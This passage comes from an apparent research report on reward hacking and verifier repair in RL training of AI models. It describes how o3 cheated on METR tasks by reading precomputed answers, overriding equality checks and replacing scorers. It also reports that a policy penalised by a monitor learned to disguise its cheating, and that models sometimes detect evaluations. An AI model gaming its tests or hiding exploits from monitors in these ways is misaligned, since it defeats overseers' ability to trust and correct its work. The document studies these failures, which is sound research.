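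Other evidence agrees with the paired comparison. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Thaman on which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what OpenAI's o3 model did when human instructions conflicted with a grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

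These comparisons support the view that reasoning training increases exploitation. They are weaker evidence about how RLVR compares with RLHF, because none includes a model trained from the same starting point for the same length of time on human preferences.

### What finished models show

METR's 2025 observations are an early and well-documented example of exploitation by finished models. An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. On one task in RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, it eventually cheated in every run. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR thought one reason might be that the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea.

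The exploits took some skill. On a task to write a fast GPU kernel, o3 searched the running program for the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the command that made the timer wait. On another task, it changed how Python tested equality so that any output would seem to match. On a third, it replaced the scoring program with one that always gave full marks.

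Ignorance of the designers' intentions does not seem to explain this. After o3 had planned the first exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On a separate optimisation task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat and 70% when told not to reward hack. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so a small effect could have gone undetected. But the instructions clearly did not stop o3 from planning to cheat.

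All of this is indirect evidence about training. As METR points out, the model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation. Its behaviour is evidence that cheating was rewarded in similar environments during training, and METR considers its tests closer to those environments than to the ones developers use for training on human preferences. But a model could also first discover an exploit during the evaluation. The same cheating rate could result from frequent rewards for cheating in training or from a scoring function that happens to be easy to read.

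A later audit found the same shortcut seen in Qwen-Turbo's rollouts during training. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. According to Rogero, the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. On the same benchmark, 38% of the unmonitored Qwen model's passes were hacked. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two teams used different detectors and definitions.

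### Changes between model generations

Rates of test exploitation have fallen between some model generations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in *Reward Hacking*, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks with no legitimate solution.

| Evaluation | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% |
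| Same, with an instruction against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer's graphical interface | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Same, with an instruction against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model also responded much better to the instruction, which had not helped Opus 4.6 on the graphical tasks. Because an agent can succeed on these tasks only by cheating, the cheating rates are likely to be far higher than in everyday use.

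Later figures are not comparable with those in the table. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 took certain unwanted actions, all aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but most completions presumably offer no opportunity to exploit a test. The card for the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, rates the risk from misalignment as low, and the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. These are judgements of overall risk and do not give a rate of test exploitation.

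The trend varies across companies. Rogero reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, though METR did not regard the results as a robust measure of the model's abilities. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for GPT models, while results from the ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same pattern, except for Claude models.

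A low rate can also mean that the model detected the test. In September 2026 OpenAI amended the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The company advises reading the results alongside evidence that the model sometimes detects that it is being evaluated. It also tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded.

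### Larger programs and thinner tests

SpecBench distinguishes passing the visible tests from building a working program. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent can run the visible tests, most of which exercise one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. A reference program passes both sets, so every task is solvable.

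Zhao and colleagues define the *reward hacking gap* as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the reference program. The gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor of the gap on any single task.

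Part of the trend may come from the larger programs having fewer tests for their size. The short tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while the long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 tests, so the number of tests per thousand lines falls from about ten to just over one. A real project with more tests might show a smaller increase.

Deliberate exploits, the kind of cheating the Qwen monitor is meant to detect, were rare and do not explain most of the gap between visible and hidden test results. More often, agents wrote each feature as a separate piece that passed its own tests but did not work with the others. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that much of the gap reflects limited ability. This behaviour is closer to passing thin tests without trying to cheat, so calling it "hacking" implies more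 intent than the results support.

Optimising for a proxy can reduce true performance even when the model's parameters never change. In one compiler task, a search program had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write a series of candidates and kept the one that scored best on the visible tests. One candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another was a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden tests. The search chose the table because its proxy score was higher, and true performance fell from 43% to zero.

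Adding visible tests that combined features shrank the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed it on several others. More tests seem to help when an agent can build the right design but has had no reason to, and help much less when it can't.

### What selective disclosure hides

The most useful figures for judging the theorems would be the share of accepted training rollouts that exploit the verifier and how that share changes over a run. Outside researchers usually cannot calculate either figure. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training environments or rollouts of the leading closed models. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the training data or methods for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

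Without that information, a low rate in a finished model could mean that the developer repaired its verifiers so that exploits never earned a reward, or that a monitor suppressed the obvious ones. The model may also have cheated freely in training but not in use. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has adopted a technique intended to achieve something like this last outcome, which involves telling the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed. In experiments, this greatly reduced the harmful behaviour that otherwise accompanied learning to cheat. If the developer repaired its verifiers, the proxy was better than the theorems assume, but if the model cheated only in training, the proxy could have been just as bad as they assume without this showing in the finished model's record.

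Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests. Even an evaluator with full transcripts may miss some cheating. When METR searched one set of runs with two methods, both found the same two cases of cheating, but one method alone found two more, and the other alone found one more.

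Disclosure can also make the problem look more common than it is. A team has good reason to publish a run that went wrong if it has a monitor that fixes the problem, and much less reason to write about a run in which nothing happened. The Qwen results show that a realistic run can drift heavily towards shortcuts, but not how often this happens.

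## Changing the reward during training

A developer who discovers an exploit can repair the verifier, withdraw the task or stop the run. The incomplete-proxy theorem instead assumes that the robot optimises one proxy forever, without intervention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two kinds of intervention can make the robot useful even though its proxy stays incomplete. These results keep the theorem's compactness assumption and also assume that true utility is concave, the resource constraint is convex and both are smooth.

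### Two remedies in the theorem's own model

One remedy is to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. In the two-attribute example, suppose the programmer must keep spending an hour on readability. The only way to raise the proxy is to spend the other hour on tests, which brings true utility to its maximum of 0. If readability is instead fixed at half an hour, the tests get an hour and a half, and true utility reaches only −0.29.

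Software tasks contain a partial version of this remedy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks with one list of tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing and another of tests that passed before and must still pass. The second list preserves existing behaviour only where a test covers it.

The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. At each check, the designer looks at what the robot has done and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot is wasteful, because it might destroy a huge amount of readability for a tiny gain on the tests. The best guarantee then comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

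Under Theorem 3, the proxy should contain the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most utility gained per unit of resource. Close to the current state, any efficient move that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it shifts resources from less sensitive attributes to more sensitive ones.

Proposition 4 adds a limit on the robot's speed. If the robot moves slower than ε and the designer checks it every δ units of time, it travels less than ε × δ between checks. True utility keeps improving as long as that distance stays within the region covered by Theorem 3. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive.

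Suppose the programmer starts with half an hour on tests and an hour and a half on readability. Sensitivity in this example is one divided by the hours spent, so it is 2 for tests and 0.67 for readability, and the designer chooses tests as the proxy. If the robot moves six minutes from readability to tests between checks, it reaches an hour on each after five rounds. True utility rises from −0.29 to 0, and the designer switches the robot off. If the robot moves 70 minutes before the next check, it leaves only 20 minutes for readability, and true utility falls from −0.29 to −0.59.

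Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each check, the designer lets the robot trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and freezes the rest. This leads to the best possible state (Proposition 5).

### What these conditions require of training

RLVR does not train the robot to be efficient, because a pass/fail score does not penalise wasted time. In the capped version of the example, a program at (0.4, −100) earned full reward while leaving half an hour unused.

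The designer must also know which attributes currently matter most, including those the proxy omits. Moya and colleagues' limits on verifier feedback imply that this knowledge has to come from outside the training record. RLHF has an advantage here because a labeller who compares two new responses can object to a visible flaw that nobody had listed. A test repair, by contrast, starts only after a person or a detector recognises an exploit.

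### How quickly each kind of reward is corrected

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains why some RLHF teams retrain their reward models. The first reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores, so its high scores can be unreliable. People therefore label outputs from the updated policy, and the team retrains the reward model and then the policy. This works but is slow and expensive.

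In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers, and then ran 6,000 PPO steps. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth under every design they tested. Policies that had overoptimised early often failed to recover unless they were restarted from the original model.

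RLVR allows repairs during a training run. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of honest and cheating examples, then trained it for 160 steps on 256 software repositories with known loopholes, such as editable tests. When a passing rollout showed signs of an exploit, a larger model wrote a repair. The repair took effect only if it left the task description intact, blocked the exploit and still accepted known good solutions. The system then copied accepted repairs to similar repositories.

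The held-out tasks kept their loopholes. The last column of the table gives the share of these tasks that the model truly solved at least once in eight attempts. Before reinforcement learning, that share was 24.2%.

| Verifier | Exploits in training | Exploits on held-out tasks | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repaired | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Repaired before training, 9 of 256 tasks | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
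| Repaired before training, 192 of 256 tasks | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Repaired during training | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Same, with a 20-step delay | 0.2% | 0.3% | 45.0% |
| Same, with a 50-step delay | 0.4% | 0.2% | 39.2% |
| Repaired only after exploits had taken over | 1.4% | 85.7% | 25.8% |

Exploits took off at step 72 in the unrepaired run, so even a repair delayed by 50 steps came early enough to prevent this. In the last row, the repair came too late. Exploits on the training tasks disappeared within two steps, but the model still used them on most held-out attempts 80 steps later. Correcting the reward stopped the exploits where the loopholes were closed but did not remove the habit elsewhere. Proposition 4 does not model this effect, because its robot follows each new proxy without carrying over habits from the old one.

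Two alternatives to repair did badly. When the team withdrew every task that set off the detector, 251 of the 256 tasks were gone by step 55, and the policy exploited the few that remained. When the team penalised rollouts that a monitoring model judged to be cheating, the policy learned to disguise the cheating, for instance by calling the loading of stored test data "preheating" a cache. The monitor caught fewer than 1% of exploits after step 67, so the training had removed information that the designer needed in order to intervene.

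How long a team has to change the reward depends on the exploit. The 10% tolerance in the arithmetic experiments had caused its damage by about step 50, while the shortcut in the train puzzles took about 250 steps to matter. A 50-step delay would be too long in the arithmetic experiments but harmless in the train puzzles.

RLVR seems quicker to correct than RLHF. Lu and colleagues secured all 256 repositories with 11 newly written repairs and 341 copies, using about half an hour of GPU time, whereas each RLHF round needs new judgements from people. But RLVR also optimises harder, and the condition in Proposition 4 depends on the product of speed and delay. An exploit may also go unnoticed for months, as in OpenAI's infrastructure case, where detection took more than two. A fair comparison would need records from large runs, under each kind of reward, showing how many updates pass between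 an exploit's first appearance and its correction. Neither small experiment provides these, so it is unclear which regime comes closer to meeting the condition.

### How well repairs work

Repairing a verifier can make it worse. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits in SWE-bench tasks, then ran the tests on the reference patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected the reference patch. Typical causes were a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. If a team added such a test to its reward, correct patches would fail, and only patches that matched the test's mistake could pass.

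Having another model check the repairs did not solve the problem. In a run without the check against reference fixes, a judging model classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but Rajan confirmed only one by running the tests on both the reference fixes and the exploits. Selecting tests by running them worked much better. In later work on the SWE-smith data, Rajan obtained tests that passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong patch for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

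Such a test blocks one known patch, but a policy may find another. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) therefore repeat the process with three roles in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier to block the exploit, and a solver checks that a legitimate solution still passes. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which helps a weaker model find exploits that a stronger one might find without seeing the code.

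On KernelBench, where all the tasks share one verifier, these repairs cut the success rate of a stronger attacker from 76% to 0%. On 77 varied Terminal Bench tasks, the rate fell from 39% to 17%. The repairs also lowered the share of legitimate attempts that passed on Terminal Bench, from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the team had replaced the solver with a single reference program to save computing power. The fixer then blocked a standard way of loading custom GPU code, and the final verifier rejected every honest attempt until the team had a model relax it.

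Some exploits cannot be fixed this way. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated repair with a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks. The comparison used 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the attacker.

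| Verifier | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed when the attacker reads the verifier | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| One repair, no validation | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| One repair, validated | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Repeated repair, validated | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated repair was clearly better, but an attacker who could read the verifier's code still succeeded most of the time. A policy in training does not normally see that code, although it may learn about the verifier through trial and error over thousands of rollouts.

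Human repair is slower. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent a total of 404 hours on 200 flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks, or about two hours per task. Most of the repairs dealt with faulty grading set-ups or requirements missing from the instructions. The engineers did not write new tests, so where the main problem was tests that missed part of the change, they repaired one task and discarded 33. This may partly explain why Rajan still found exploits in nearly a quarter of the tasks sampled afterwards.

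### Whether a fixed reward can last

The Qwen Team concludes in *The Verification Horizon* that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Its evidence includes the earlier pair of coding runs, one with a regularly updated monitor and one with no monitor. These runs show that the monitoring system helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the updates. A third run with a fixed monitor would show this.

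The paper also describes reward hacking as inevitable under sustained optimisation of an imperfect objective. It cites Skalse and colleagues, but their theorem does not show that training will find a harmful policy. The paper's other theoretical support is Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program behaves as specified. This rules out a perfect general-purpose verifier, but not a fixed verifier that accepts only programs it can prove correct and rejects some good ones.

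A reward can stop being effective in two ways. It can saturate, which does no damage by itself, or the policy can learn to exploit it. Only exploitation resembles the theorem's prediction.

Lu and colleagues' results support part of the Qwen position. When the repairing model worked on each task separately before training, it repaired only nine, and two of the eight families of loopholes were discovered only as the policy improved. On 32 other tasks, whose only weakness was having too few test examples, a policy found formulas that fitted those examples. Adding tests during training cut exploits on these tasks from 22.3% to 2.1%.

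But the same study contains a strong counterexample. When the team copied the early repairs to similar tasks and then left the verifier alone, exploits stayed at 0.05% of training rollouts, although 64 of the 256 tasks still had open loopholes. The model solved 41.7% of held-out tasks, compared with 46.7% under continuing repair, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. With three quarters of the loopholes closed, exploits apparently earned reward too rarely to become common. The MBPP experiment, in which weak fixed tests did no measurable harm, also supports this conclusion. Both experiments are evidence against a universal claim about fixed rewards, but they used small models and short runs, so they are weaker evidence about what a much stronger policy would do.

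Changing a verifier can also make it less accurate. The Qwen Team revised the instructions for an AI judge of large programs several times. The judge's success rate at picking the best of several programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, then fell to 59.6% when the team added more rules. The team lists training the judge and the policy together as future work.

### Verifiers that are nearly exact

A fixed verifier is easiest to justify when it makes almost no errors. Rajan tested the graders of 40 scientific tasks by corrupting the reference outputs in 780 ways, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows. Thirty-five graders rejected every output that was clearly wrong by more than their stated precision. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to results with the locations missing.

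Formal proof checking comes closer still, because a proof assistant such as Lean tests each step against fixed rules of logic. If the checker works properly, a more capable policy is no more likely than a weak one to get an invalid proof accepted. The software around the checker can still be faulty. In one Terminal-Bench task, an attacker that had read the verifier used a custom command to disable the central check, then passed with a Lean proof. A repair to the grader blocked this method.

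A valid proof may still establish the wrong theorem. Suppose a designer wants a verified sorting program but requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and its proof is valid. The designer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. In this report's terms, the response is an accepted error, and a better proof checker would not catch it.

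The more tasks such a mistake affects, the more training would amplify it. A misstated theorem in a single task, like a wrong entry in an answer key, teaches the policy little that transfers to other tasks. But if the policy writes its own formal statements, it can exploit the loophole on every task by choosing statements that are too easy. The Lean bypass doesn't show how often either problem occurs. Finding out would require people to compare formal statements with what their designers meant, and automatic checking was supposed to replace that kind of judgement.
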